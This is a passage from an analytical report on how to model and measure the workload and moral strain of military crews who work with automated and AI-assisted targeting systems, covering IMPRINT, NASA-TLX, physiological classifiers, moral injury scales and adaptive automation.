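The first three activities produce design ideas, and the other three refine them. A plain timeline covers little more than the fifth activity. *A Strategy for Determining Optimal Crewing in Future Vertical Lift* (2019), a paper from the same programme, gives a good reason to do the others too. Traditional ways of dividing work between people and automation use the strengths of automation but not those of people, cope badly with unusual events and underestimate how much work it takes to manage the automation.

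Ernst and her colleagues applied the method to an attack mission of the Future Attack Reconnaissance Aircraft, a planned helicopter, to examine different crews and ways of dividing the work. The Army cancelled the helicopter in 2024, so nobody will be able to compare the analysis with the experience of a crew flying it in service.

### Scoring the demand of a task

A timeline shows that two tasks overlap, but not whether a person can do both at once. In 1984, J. H. McCracken and T. B. Aldrich published a way to assess this for a planned Army helicopter. In their method, called VACP, analysts score each task from 0 to 7 for its visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor demand (movements such as pressing a button or steering). Each scale comes with descriptions so that different analysts give similar scores to the same task.

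Suppose a radio message with a map reference arrives while the operator is checking a vehicle. With scores from a widely used version of the scales, the overlap looks like this:

| Task | Visual | Auditory | Cognitive | Psychomotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a vehicle, weigh several signs, press "reject" | 4.0 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Listen to the message and remember the map reference | 0 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 0 |
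| Both at once | 4.0 | 4.9 | 12.1 | 2.2 |

Both tasks require thought, and their cognitive scores add up to 12.1 on a scale that ends at 7. The operator will probably forget the map reference, misjudge the vehicle or put one of the tasks off. A designer might miss this conflict because one task uses the eyes and the other the ears.

The decimals make the scores look more precise than they are. Adding the scores also assumes that two tasks scoring 3 are together as demanding as one task scoring 6, which may be wrong if switching between the two tasks is hard. In *Modeling the workload-performance relationship*, Cassenti, Kelley and Carlson point out that the Army's software for predicting workload relies on experts' ratings of tasks. They ran four studies to improve the software with data on how people's performance changes as mental demands increase.

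### How IMPRINT works

That software is the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, or IMPRINT, from the US Army Research Laboratory. It simulates people carrying out a network of tasks and adds up the demands on each person every time a task starts. Mitchell and Samms (2009), in *Using IMPRINT to Translate Human Performance into System and Mission Effectiveness*, list what goes in and what comes out:

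| What analysts enter | What they get back |
|---|---|
| The mission, with standards for time and accuracy | How long the mission takes and how often it succeeds |
| The tasks and the order in which they can follow each other | The same results for each function and task |
| The time, accuracy and workload scores of each task, and who does it | Each person's workload over time |
| Training, stressors and a workload threshold | The tasks that each person was doing when workload was high |

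Analysts have used the tool for very different crews. Hunn and Heuckeroth used task data they had collected in the field to model the operators of the Army's Shadow drone. In *Task Analysis and Predictive Workload Modeling for Autonomous Aircraft*, engineers used the tool to find tasks that an autonomous system could take over from two pilots.

When a simulated person's workload exceeds the threshold, that person drops a task, ignores a new one or does the tasks one after the other, so the mission may take longer or fail. A threshold set too low makes the simulated crew give up too early, and one set too high lets it do things that no real crew could.

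Researchers have never agreed on the workload score above which a person counts as overloaded. Mitchell and Samms report in *Predicting the Consequences of Workload Management Strategies with Human Performance Modeling* that earlier studies used overall thresholds of 60, 40 and 7. Engineers didn't find a single number convincing, because crew members do very different jobs. A tank driver's workload might peak at 200 and a loader's at 60, so both would count as overloaded with a threshold of 40. The driver might score only 31 while the tank stands still.

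Mitchell and Samms therefore set separate workload thresholds for every crew member in every part of the mission. They first simulated an existing tank and used each person's highest and average workload as the thresholds. Then they simulated the same tank with an aid for the driver and a new display for the loader. If workload stayed the same or fell, they recommended further tests. If it rose, they recommended checking whether better performance made up for the increase. They concluded that this equipment could reduce workload and improve performance.

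Comparing the new tank with the old one is easier to defend than setting a universal limit, but it shows only whether the new tank would be harder to operate, not whether the old one was manageable. If the old tank's crew is already overloaded, the limit for the new one will be too high. The method is also harder to apply to an AI targeting system, because a crew that used to search for targets and now checks the software's suggestions is no longer doing the same tasks.

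### Two soldiers or three

In the early 2000s the US Army wanted a lighter tank and hoped to reduce its crew from four soldiers to two. Building several versions to try this out would have been slow and expensive, so analysts modelled four ways of dividing the work in IMPRINT and went through the models with soldiers:

| Crew | Finding |
|---|---|
| A commander and a gunner who also drives | They could not shoot while moving |
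| A gunner and a commander who also drives | The highest workload of all |
| A driver and a commander who also shoots | The best division for two people, with a commander responsible for a single vehicle |
| A commander, a gunner and a driver | Two people could look for threats |

Mitchell and Samms report that the analysis led the Army to consider a two-soldier crew high risk and to change the crew size in its requirements. The main contractor made the third soldier a gunner. Because the analysis used a computer model, the Army could change the crew size before the tank was built.

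A later part of the work was less careful. In two of a platoon's three tanks, the gunner would also have to monitor a robotic vehicle, and so do two visual searches at once. The conflict between two such tasks scores 0.7 to 0.9 in the table the analysts used. They seem to have read the upper figure as a 90 per cent loss of accuracy. They concluded that the gunner might miss nine out of ten threats, and that the enemy could destroy the tank nine times out of ten.

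A conflict rating is far from enough to predict how many tanks would survive. It describes how strongly two tasks compete, and nobody had shown that it equals the share of targets a person misses. A crew that misses a threat also doesn't always lose its tank. The analysts' basic concern that some tasks would clash was right, and they had better evidence for it. Joyner (2006) examined whether people could act as gunners while monitoring, managing or remotely steering a ground robot in a simulation. Mitchell and Samms cite the published version of this research, by Chen and Joyner, as having replicated results from the Army's models.

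The Army cancelled the programme in 2009, but the question of crew size came up again. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that a draft requirement for a new infantry fighting vehicle called for two crew members instead of the three in the Bradley it would replace. The Army had already tried out modified Bradleys with two. The old study does not prove that two crew members would be too few for the new vehicle, because newer software may take over more of the work.

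Crews can still need more people than planners expected. According to Breaking Defense's *More soldiers, control vehicles may be required* (2024), one unit testing early robotic combat vehicles decided that it needed three control vehicles for every two robots. The Army had expected two, and the additional vehicle also needs a crew.

### The moment automation takes over

Automation can create work that the model doesn't contain. Adaptive automation takes over tasks when a person has too much to do and gives them back when there is less. On a simple timeline, the person's workload drops as soon as the software takes over. Charles Rowan, a US Army officer, tested whether this happens in *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (2023).

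Rowan used a NASA computer task that resembles flying. People had to keep a marker on target, watch instruments, manage fuel and answer radio calls at the same time. He modelled each version of the task in IMPRINT, then made a second set of models with the help of three people who had at least 20 hours of practice. Both sets showed similar patterns of workload. He then ran three experiments and analysed data from 40 people in each.

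In the first experiment, people's pupils, heartbeats and ratings of their own workload differed between an easy and a hard version of the task. When some of the work was automated in the second experiment, people performed better and the measurements indicated a lower workload.

The third experiment was about the changeovers. Each person worked for 20 minutes, and the difficulty, the automation or both changed every five minutes. In the original models, workload fell immediately when the automation took over. But pupil size differed significantly before and after a changeover, whether Rowan compared 5, 15 or 30 seconds on each side. People's own ratings also differed over the 30-second periods. Rowan concluded that the changeover itself takes effort for a while, probably because people have to notice what the system is now doing and adjust to it. He added this effort to the models as a separate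 task, and the modelled workload then rose at each changeover.

The result is plausible, but the extra workload is hard to isolate. Some changeovers also changed the difficulty, which would itself affect people's pupil size and ratings. Pupil size also changes with light and surprise. Rowan revised the models after his last experiment, so they still need to be tested on new people. The participants were staff, faculty and students at a US Navy graduate school, and none had to decide whether to attack anyone.

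Even a short changeover could reduce how many of the ten objects the operator can check. If software takes over the routing of the drone halfway through and the operator needs ten seconds to understand the new route, only 170 seconds are left for checking. At 25 seconds each, that is enough for six objects instead of seven, unless the automation saves at least five seconds elsewhere.

### How well the predictions hold up

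Rowan's experiments suggest that such models are fairly good at predicting which of two situations will be harder. A designer often needs to know more, such as how much harder that situation will be or whether the crew will start making mistakes.

*A Procedure for Collecting Mental Workload Data During an Experiment* (Mitchell, Abounader and colleagues, 2009) compared IMPRINT's predictions with the behaviour of six soldiers, who formed two simulated tank crews and carried out eight missions over two days. They rated their workload from 1 ("nothing to do") to 5 ("behind on tasks") whenever the simulation paused. The models had predicted that radio messages would cause problems if soldiers had to deal with them during other tasks.

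This happened to the platoon leader, who missed a position that came over the radio while he was looking for another on the map. He then passed on the wrong coordinates and missed a further message while trying to correct them. But his own ratings, unlike the predictions, showed no high workload. He said his tasks were going well or that he had more than enough time.

Either the model overestimated his workload, or he didn't notice that he was overloaded. His mistakes point to the second explanation, but he had practised for only one day, and unfamiliar equipment can also cause mistakes. The IMPRINT analysts observed him themselves, so they knew which mistakes to look for. They also didn't compare how often he made such mistakes with and without other tasks.

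The platoon sergeant's workload was even harder to assess. He missed threats and messages, crashed a drone into a tree and fell asleep during one mission, yet in all eight missions he reported that his tasks were going well. He made most of his mistakes while operating the drone and doing something else at the same time, which suggests overload. But someone who falls asleep may well have too little to do, and a model that predicts only overload would miss that.

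The predictions for the gunners fitted better. The models had predicted the lowest workload for them, and both gunners often said they had little or nothing to do. But Mitchell and colleagues could not calculate how closely the workload ratings matched the predictions, because the pauses were meant for another part of the test, there were too few ratings, and it was often unclear what a soldier had been doing just before giving one.

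The analysts could make a proper comparison for speech. Across 3,874 radio messages, predicted and actual speaking times had a correlation of 0.649, so the predictions accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation. However, the analysts calculated the predictions from the number of words the soldiers had actually spoken, so they tested whether IMPRINT can estimate how long a known sentence takes to say, not whether it can predict how much a crew will talk. The correlation also does not show whether the predicted times were consistently too long or too short, because doubling every prediction would leave it unchanged.

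The evidence supports using these models to compare designs and find tasks that clash, but not treating a workload score as proof that a crew can carry out a mission. Roth and colleagues recommend testing new cockpit technology with people, using several measures and a range of realistic scenarios, including unusual and mentally difficult ones. A good model can help choose those scenarios by identifying where the crew is most likely to struggle.

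### What the timeline leaves out

The workload modelling tool IMPRINT can account for heat and cold, and analysts can define other stressors themselves, according to Josephine Wojciechowski of the Army Research Laboratory. They could assume that a frightened operator needs 30 seconds per object instead of 25, which would reduce the number of checks that fit in the available time from seven to six, but they would have to invent the extra five seconds. Fear may also change the decision itself, as in the police shooting experiment, and a model of task times alone would not show this.

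Responsibility is even harder to include. On the scale used above, pressing a button has a psychomotor score of 2.2 even if it releases a weapon. The analyst can give the decision behind the strike a higher cognitive score, but the cognitive scale describes only how complicated a judgement is. The decision to strike a clearly identified soldier may be simple and still trouble the operator for years.

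A typical simulation covers one mission, and the simulated operator starts every run equally rested, so it misses the fatigue that builds up over weeks. Analysts could run a second version with slower and less accurate checks to represent a crew in its fourth week of night shifts, but they would need measurements from such crews to know how much slower and less accurate to make them.

AI causes a different problem because its mistakes change the operator's task. Suppose one of the ten objects has a label that looks wrong, and the operator needs 60 seconds to investigate it. The ten checks then take 9 × 25 + 60 = 285 seconds instead of 250. If the label was wrong, the operator may trust the software less and spend 35 seconds on each object after that. Analysts can include such reactions in a simulation, but before the system exists they don't know how often the software will be wrong or which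 of its mistakes people will notice. An update can change both after the crew has learned what to look out for.

As with fan-out, the result is misleading if the analysts time operators who have stopped checking properly. If those operators spend only ten seconds on each object, the ten checks take 100 seconds, or 56 per cent of the available time. The design then passes, because this is well below the 70 per cent ceiling.

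## Measuring workload and emotional strain in trials

Once crews can try a system in a simulator, testers can measure how hard the work is instead of estimating it. They can ask the crew, give the crew an extra task and see how well they do it, or record signals from their bodies. These methods work reasonably well for workload over minutes and hours, but much less well for fear and guilt.

### Asking people how hard it was

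*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, describes the 16 experiments behind the most widely used workload questionnaire, which Mullins and Fiore gave their soldiers. After a task, people rate six aspects of it on scales from 0 to 100. Then, for each of the 15 possible pairs of aspects, they choose the one that contributed more to their workload. An aspect's weight is the number of times they choose it, from 0 to 5.

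Suppose an operator has just checked twelve highlighted vehicles in two minutes:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 15 | 1,150 |

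The workload score is 1,150 / 15, or about 77. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) points out that researchers often skip the weighting and take the plain average of the six ratings. Here that average is 60. If a contract set a limit of 70, this operator would count as overloaded on the weighted score but not on the plain average, so the contract has to specify which one to use.

Only the frustration scale covers feelings. People use it to rate how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed they felt. According to NASA's manual, an earlier version of the questionnaire also had a stress scale, but the developers found that it overlapped with frustration. If this operator's frustration had been 100 instead of 50, the weighted score would have risen only from 77 to 80. Testers interested in emotional strain should therefore look at the separate ratings, though even these won't show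 whether an operator was annoyed by the software or upset about the target.

Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, used ratings by 20 Finnish F/A-18 pilots from 716 simulator missions to test whether all six of the index's scales are necessary. Leaving out physical demand hardly changed how the missions ranked (a correlation of 0.98 with the full unweighted score), and a score based only on mental demand, time pressure and frustration still had a correlation of 0.83. These correlations are bound to be high because the shortened scores use some of the same ratings as the full one, and they don't show whether the questionnaire measures the pilots' workload.

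The paper may also contain a mistake. In its text, mental demand and effort have the highest average ratings, but in its table, frustration averages 54.7 and effort only 41.1. If someone swapped the two labels, the recommended short version should include effort instead of frustration, which is the only scale about feelings.

A more basic objection is that averaging the ratings assumes the step from 20 to 40 means as much as the step from 70 to 90, which nobody can check. Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to the score on similar grounds. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, compared it with a newer questionnaire on ordinary computer tasks. They found little evidence that the two agreed or that either reliably detected differences in demand.

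The questionnaire is still useful for comparing two displays with the same crew, especially if the difference is large. A fixed limit, such as a score of 70, is harder to defend. People also forget how a busy moment felt, but testers can help them remember by replaying a recording of the mission. NASA's manual reports that in two simulations, ratings given during a replay closely matched those given during the task.

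### The Bedford scale

The Bedford scale, which British researchers developed with pilots, gives one number from 1 to 10 for how much mental capacity a person had to spare. Three questions lead to it:

1. Could you complete the task? If not, the rating is 10.
2. Was the workload tolerable? If not, the rating is between 7 and 9.
3. Was it satisfactory without any reduction? If not, the rating is between 4 and 6, and otherwise between 1 and 3.

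NASA's *Cognitive Workload Assessment Methods* (2023) recommends the Task Load Index while engineers are still changing a design, because it shows where the load comes from, and the Bedford scale for the final check. Spacecraft must be rated 3 or less on the Bedford scale for nominal tasks and 6 or less for off-nominal ones. Koch's demand has no such limits, but a defence ministry could copy these into a contract.

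But it would first have to change the definitions. NASA describes nominal tasks as "critical or frequent" and off-nominal tasks as "non-critical or infrequent". Defending a frigate against missiles is both critical and infrequent, so it fits both descriptions, and a manufacturer would naturally choose the looser limit. The limits also have no minimum, so an operator who is bored or approves every vehicle at a glance may honestly give a rating of 1 and pass, unless the contract also requires a test for missed errors.

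### Giving people a second task

Testers can also measure an operator's spare capacity without asking for an opinion. They give the operator a simple extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. According to a report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, the basic method is to compare how well people do this task alone with how well they do it alongside the main one.

Suppose an operator needs 0.5 seconds to press the button when doing nothing else, 0.9 seconds while checking vehicles on the old display, and 0.7 seconds while checking them on the new one. Checking vehicles adds 0.4 seconds with the old display but only 0.2 with the new one, so the new display probably leaves the operator more attention to spare.

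Response times on an extra task indicate workload only if people put the main task first. Many of Cummings's missile operators answered their messages before dealing with urgent targets, so their quick replies were a sign that they were neglecting the targets. The extra task must also use the same mental resources as the main task. Having operators answer a beep by speaking may tell testers little about the workload from an overcrowded screen, whereas a light may interfere with the visual search they want to measure.

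The extra task can spoil other measurements too. Wilson, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Measures of Cognitive Load Using Deep Multi-Modal Learning*, tried one with ten people in a flight simulator but dropped it because the participants' body signals had started to follow its rhythm. Testers can reduce these problems by using a task that belongs to the job, such as answering Cummings's questions from a simulated superior.

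### Signals from the body

Sensors can record continuously without interrupting anyone. *Cognitive Workload*, a research project's guide, lists how several signals usually change when people have to think harder. The table adds some of the other things that can change them:

| Signal | Usual change with higher workload | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) | Faster and more regular beats | Movement, speech, fear |
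| Skin conductance (how easily a tiny current passes through the skin) | Rises as the person sweats | Heat, movement, surprise |
| Pupil size | Larger | Darkness, surprise |
| Electrical activity of the brain (EEG) | Stronger slow waves at the front of the head | Blinking, tense muscles |
| Oxygen in the blood at the front of the brain (fNIRS) | Rises, then may fall if the person gives up | Head movement, loose sensors |

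Pupil size changes for reasons other than workload, which can easily mislead testers. If a new targeting display is brighter than the old one, operators' pupils will shrink, and the new display will seem easier to use even if it is harder. The testers would have to match the brightness of the two screens before comparing them.

Physiological signals are harder to measure in aircraft. *On Error Classification from Physiological Signals within Airborne Environment* (2025) lists movement, electromagnetic interference and the need for sensors that don't get in the way as difficulties. To find out how strongly shaking affects optical brain sensors, researchers at the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) put ten people on a helicopter seat and simulated turbulence with a moving platform.

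People also differ so much that a single reading means little. A heart rate of 85 may be normal for one operator and a sign of great strain in another. Testers therefore need a baseline for each person, recorded on an ordinary day and preferably in the chair used for the trial.

### Turning signals into a workload level

Skin sensors measure workload only indirectly, so researchers train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples which patterns go with high or low load. Wilson and colleagues trained theirs on 40 people, including pilots and complete beginners, who flew in a simulator while wearing a virtual reality headset and a wristband. The classifier separated low from high load with about 80 per cent accuracy in people it had not been trained on, but accuracy fell to about 60 per cent with three levels of load.

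The classifier was trained on labels from the participants' own questionnaires. It therefore predicts what people would say about their workload and can reproduce mistakes that many of them share, although it is often called objective. Wrist movement was the most informative signal. That makes sense for pilots, whose hands are busy when flying is difficult, but an operator who is thinking hard about a target may sit still.

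Wilson and colleagues also tried the classifier on five test pilots in a real C-17 transport aircraft. It classified 30 of 33 manoeuvres correctly (91 per cent). But 28 of the 33 were high-load, so a program that always answered "high" would have scored 85 per cent. The team rightly calls the result promising but inconclusive.

A newer study with real flights had much less encouraging results. For *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress* (2026), researchers at the University of Waterloo in Canada had 35 pilots fly a small Cessna while wearing a chest strap and a wristband. After a take-off, a steep turn, a stall and a landing, the pilots rated their workload and stress from 0 to 10. The researchers trained classifiers on data from 34 pilots, tested them on the remaining pilot, and repeated this until they had tested on every pilot. The best classifiers were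 right 60 per cent of the time for workload and about 61 per cent for stress, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

The classifier scored much higher when it had already seen data from the same pilot, reaching 0.79 for workload and 0.85 for stress, where 1 is perfect. But neighbouring pieces of the same manoeuvre could appear in both the training and test data. When the researchers held back a whole manoeuvre, the best scores dropped to 0.39 and 0.53. A manufacturer can therefore make a weak product look excellent by reporting only the first kind of result.

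The Waterloo researchers' classifier had to recognise whether a pilot found a manoeuvre harder than expected for that pilot and that manoeuvre, which is more difficult than telling a calm cruise from an emergency. *Multimodal Classification of Cognitive Workload Using Eye-Tracking, ECG, and Head Motion Data* reports 86 per cent accuracy in classifying three levels of workload from eye tracking in 26 simulated military missions, also for people outside the training data. Experts supplied the labels by looking at the task and the performance. Accuracy from a simulator may not carry over to the actual job, so a commander deciding whether to buy such a system should ask for tests on new people doing that job.

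Training a separate classifier for each person may improve accuracy. *One size does not fit all* (2025), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, found that individual classifiers were on average 13 per cent more accurate than a shared one. But the study had only three participants, including members of the research team, and each contributed between about seven and eleven hours of data. At that rate, a unit of 50 operators would need hundreds of hours of recordings before the system was ready.

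### Valiant Shield 2026

U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026) describes two experiments in which the US armed forces used such a classifier during Valiant Shield 2026, a large exercise held every two years. At Andersen Air Force Base in Guam, Sandro Scielzo, who had also run the F-16 simulator study with four drones, measured the workload of battle managers defending the island against simulated attacks. His colleague Anthony Nguyen did the same at Misawa Air Base in Japan with F-35 pilots training with computer-generated wingmen.

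The participants wore a device like a fitness tracker that recorded skin conductance, heart rate variability, movement and temperature. A machine-learning classifier, built and validated with data from pilots, converted the readings into a workload level. This was probably the classifier by Wilson and colleagues or a successor, since Scielzo helped develop it. Because the control room in Guam was classified, the team had to remove all wireless functions from the device and connect it by cable.

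Scielzo saw workload rise sharply when battle managers did several things at once, talking and moving items on the screen while other people spoke to them. Captain Brittnie Wedel, who led a team during the attacks, said that people nearby chatting about unrelated matters also caused her stress. Her worst moment came when several missiles were approaching and she had to explain the situation to a senior officer who wanted her recommendations.

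After each exercise, the participants met to discuss what had gone wrong, for example why a missile had got through. Large screens showed the workload peaks next to the events, so people could see whether someone had been overloaded when performance dropped. If the same person is overloaded every time a missile gets through, the unit can split that person's job between two people.

As the scenarios became harder, people reported a higher workload, but their teams also became more cohesive and performed better. Scielzo found this the most striking result and took it as a sign of highly efficient teams that adapt and solve problems together. The teams may also have improved with practice, or had too little to do in the easy scenarios. The finding depends on people's own reports, which Scielzo otherwise distrusts because some people "insist they are fine even at their breaking point" and others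 exaggerate.

The trial showed that people can wear these sensors in a secure control room during a demanding exercise and that the sensors deliver data, which is a useful answer to its most basic question. U.S. Pacific Command gives no number of participants, no accuracy for the classifier and no figures for the improvement in performance, so it remains unknown whether a classifier developed with pilots works for battle managers. The peaks are also ambiguous. Moving items on a screen moves the wrist, and talking changes breathing and heartbeat, so the device might have shown a peak at a moment the person found easy.

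The U.S. Air Force is still collecting such data. Its *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) mentions specialists analysing operators' workload at another DASH trial, in Las Vegas in July.

### When the measures disagree

Measures of workload often produce different results, which does not necessarily mean that one of them is faulty. They cover different periods, so a sensor may show a 20-second peak that an operator has forgotten by the time they complete the questionnaire. People can also keep their performance steady by trying harder, so their workload ratings rise long before they make a mistake.

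A deeper reason workload measures disagree may be that workload is not a single real thing inside a person. Babaei and colleagues explain that researchers are divided on this. If it is a single thing, all good measures should rise and fall together, but if "workload" is only a convenient name for what each test records, a Bedford rating and a heart rate need not match. One review they cite found 68 different definitions of the term, so this dispute won't be settled soon.

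Testers still have to decide whether to accept a system. Some common disagreements have likely explanations that they can check:

| What the testers find | Possible explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Good performance, high ratings | The crew is coping by working very hard | Repeat the test at the end of a long shift |
| Poor performance, low ratings | The crew has not noticed its mistakes, or has stopped checking | Replay the mistakes with the crew |
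| Strong body signals, low ratings | Movement, fear, or reluctance to admit strain | Check the movement data and ask in private |
| High ratings, weak body signals | A poor sensor, or slow and frustrating work | Look at the six separate ratings |

The platoon leader in the tank trial described earlier is an example of poor performance with low ratings. He passed on wrong coordinates and still reported that his tasks were going well. Averaging his rating with his errors would have given a middle value and hidden the problem.

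It is better to decide before the trial what each measure will be used to judge. If crews miss too many of the planted errors, the system should fail the trial, even if everyone found the work comfortable. If they catch the errors but rate their workload 8 on the Bedford scale, they have met the standard for judgement but might not be able to keep it up for a whole shift. In *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) similarly warn Pentagon testers that successful missions alone do not reveal a team's weak points. They want testers to measure the people, the machine and how the two work together.

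### Why effort, fear and guilt look alike

Skin conductance rises when the part of the nervous system that prepares the body for action becomes more active and makes the skin sweat. Wristbands may therefore record the same rise in three operators when one is searching for a vehicle among many lorries, one has just heard that a missile is heading for friendly troops, and one has noticed that the man beside the target looks like his brother.

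The Waterloo researchers give the same warning about their own results, since skin conductance can also rise because a pilot is moving, is warm, sees something new or is talking to the instructor. The pilots gave the landing the highest average workload rating and the stall, in which the pilot deliberately makes the wings lose lift, the highest average stress rating. The two ratings were correlated (0.63), but a display that reduced one would not necessarily have reduced the other.

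Better software cannot easily solve this problem. To train a classifier to recognise guilt, researchers would need reliably labelled recordings of guilt, fear and concentration. They could easily make people concentrate, but no ethics committee would let them make people believe they had killed a child. Guilt also often comes when a person is lying awake at home and not wearing a wristband.

### Questionnaires for anxiety and moral injury

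The sensors cannot show what a feeling is about, so testers have to ask. The State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, developed by the psychologist Charles Spielberger, has 20 statements about how people feel at the moment, such as "I am tense" or "I feel calm". People rate each from 1 to 4, with the calm statements scored in reverse, for a total between 20 and 80. Another 20 statements cover how anxious a person generally is. A rise from 30 before a mission to 55 afterwards suggests that the mission made the operator more anxious, and testers can add a question about the reason.

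A low anxiety score is harder to interpret than a high one. The operator may be well prepared, may not have understood what was at stake, or may not want to appear weak. Anxiety is also different from guilt. An operator who is calm after a strike may begin to doubt it weeks later, after learning who was in the house it hit.

The psychologist Brett Litz and an international group published the Moral Injury Outcome Scale in 2022 to measure such later effects. People first answer questions about an event that conflicted with their moral beliefs, then rate 14 statements from 0 to 4 by how much they agree, for a total between 0 and 56. Half the statements are about shame, such as blaming oneself, and half are about lost trust, such as no longer seeing good in other people. Some older scales mixed questions about what had happened with questions about how people felt, so a high score could mean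 many bad events or a bad reaction to one.

The separate scores for shame and lost trust matter more than their total. One operator might score 18 for shame and 2 for lost trust because he cannot forgive himself for a strike. Another might score 2 for shame and 18 for lost trust because her commanders hid the software's errors and told her it was reliable. Both total 20, but the first may need help with guilt, and the second may need an honest explanation and an apology.

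The scale cannot provide a diagnosis or show whether the guilt is justified. It also has no statements about trust in software, so researchers who want to know whether AI contributed to the guilt would have to ask separately whether the operator relied on a recommendation, could have checked it, and later learned that it was wrong.

### Why simulated deaths are not enough

Testers can use a simulator to measure whether operators stop a strike when a child appears beside the target, how long they hesitate and how anxious they feel. If many operators are badly shaken even though they know nobody has died, that is a good reason to change the system before anyone uses it. Calm reactions in the simulator are very weak evidence of how operators will respond after a real death.

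Participants in a trial know that the child on the screen does not exist. No family grieves, no investigation follows and no journalist publishes the victim's name. Moral injury can depend on all of these, and on much later events, such as having a child of one's own. Making the images more realistic or extending the trial by six months would not solve this problem, because participants would still have nothing real to regret.

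Giving people the Moral Injury Outcome Scale at the end of a simulated mission would be a mistake. They would either have no event to report or think of one from an earlier deployment. The report on the system being tested would then include low or high scores that the system had not caused.

### Following crews after real missions

The only substitute is to follow the people who use the system in service. Most of the drone crew surveys described earlier collected answers only once, so they could not show whether the symptoms began before or after the strikes. The emotional requirement drafted earlier would avoid this problem because it calls for a comparison group and repeated assessments, starting before the first mission.

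Researchers would need to know what each person experienced. A count of missions is too crude, because an operator who watched 50 empty roads may have been under less strain than one who watched a single wedding. Useful records would include the strikes each person authorised, how long they watched afterwards, which recommendations they rejected and whether anyone told them about a mistake. They would also include the software version, since an update can change the work during the study.

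People who drop out of a trial can distort its results. Suppose 200 operators start, 150 answer after a year and 9 of these have severe symptoms, which is 6 per cent. If 10 of the 50 missing people also have severe symptoms, the true rate is 9.5 per cent. The people who suffer most may be the first to leave the job, so a study limited to crews still serving could show health improving only because the sick have left. Researchers should therefore keep in touch with people who change units or leave the forces.

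Follow-up also means that the first crews bear the risk that everyone else learns from. This is hard to avoid with a new weapon, but the ministry then has a duty to offer these crews good care and to act on early results. Similarly, doctors continue to report the side effects of new drugs after approval.

### Consent, privacy and the fear of being grounded

Soldiers may find it hard to refuse when a superior asks them to wear a sensor. In Mansikka and Virtanen's study, the pilots gave written consent, but the ratings came from mandatory training in which filling in the questionnaire was routine. Finnish guidelines did not require ethics committee approval to analyse such data afterwards. This exemption is reasonable for anonymous ratings of simulator missions, but less so for records of guilt after a strike, where consent means little unless people can refuse without their commander finding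 out.

The debriefings in Guam also showed that privacy is difficult to protect. Displaying when someone was overloaded can help a team, but it also shows colleagues and superiors who struggled. Major Robert Pluneda, who studies the effects of flight on the body at Misawa, said the aim was not to grade anyone differently. A commander who has seen the screen may still remember it when choosing whom to promote. Averaging the scores doesn't protect people in small crews. In a crew of two, each person can work out the other's score from the average and their own.

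Pilots already have reason to hide their problems, since they can lose permission to fly after a psychiatric diagnosis. A workload peak is not a diagnosis, but they may fear that someone will treat it as one. Grounding people whom a classifier flags as overloaded would be unfair even if the classifier were fairly good. Suppose 5 of 100 operators are overloaded during a shift and the classifier is right 80 per cent of the time about both the overloaded and the others. It flags 4 of the 5, but also 19 of the other 95, so 19 of the 23 operators grounded would not have been overloaded.

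Fear of being grounded also makes the data less accurate, because frightened operators will report that they are fine and the ministry will conclude that the system is harmless. A written promise not to use the data for promotions or fitness decisions therefore makes the measurements more accurate as well as fairer. Researchers outside the chain of command could keep individual records, show people their own results and give commanders only results for larger groups. They would have to explain in advance when they would break confidentiality, for example if someone was in immediate danger of suicide.

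It is harder to decide what should happen to the records after a wrongful strike. An investigator might want to use them to check whether the operator was overloaded. A long peak in the trace could help an operator who is being blamed for a badly designed job, but a calm trace could be used as evidence of carelessness, even though boredom, good training or a loose wristband can produce the same signals. Before crews put the sensor on, they should know who may demand the recording and how long it will be kept.

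## What to change when a mission asks too much

Suppose a trial shows that one operator can properly check only four of the twelve highlighted vehicles before the aircraft has to leave. Designers can add software to take over some of the operator's other work. The commander can settle some decisions before take-off, add a second operator, or send the aircraft to look for fewer vehicles. Much of the recent research is about the software, which is the easiest of these changes to test in a laboratory, but looking for fewer vehicles might help the operator more.

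### Software that steps in when an operator falls behind

Koch's institute, Fraunhofer FKIE, built a system for naval air defence that uses adaptive automation, the approach that Rowan tested. Its diagnostic part is called RASMUS (Real-time Assessment of Multidimensional User State). Fuchs (2023), in *Dynamische Adaptierung der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion auf der Basis mentaler Zustände*, a German dissertation, added the part that chooses the help. The operator identifies unknown contacts on a map, warns some of them and engages hostile ones. Meanwhile, the system runs through a loop:

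1. It records the operator's pupils, breathing, heartbeat and mouse clicks, and counts the open tasks.
2. If the operator fails to do a task correctly in time, it checks for a critical mental state, such as high workload or attention on the wrong task. Workload counts as critical if at least three of the five readings do.
3. It chooses a form of help that fits both the mental state and the tasks waiting.
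4. It checks whether the problem has gone, then withdraws the help or tries another kind.

The system waits for a missed deadline before helping, because people can often cope by trying harder, and help that comes too early can make them complacent. But by then something has already gone wrong. Being five seconds late to identify a distant aircraft hardly matters, but if the threat is a missile, the help may come too late.

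There are five kinds of help:

| What the system finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| High workload, few mouse clicks | Shows hints about the tasks to be done |
| High workload, many mouse clicks | Identifies some contacts by itself |
| High workload and attention on the wrong task, while an urgent task waits | Holds back less important tasks |
| Attention on the wrong task, while an urgent task waits | Points an arrow at the most urgent task |
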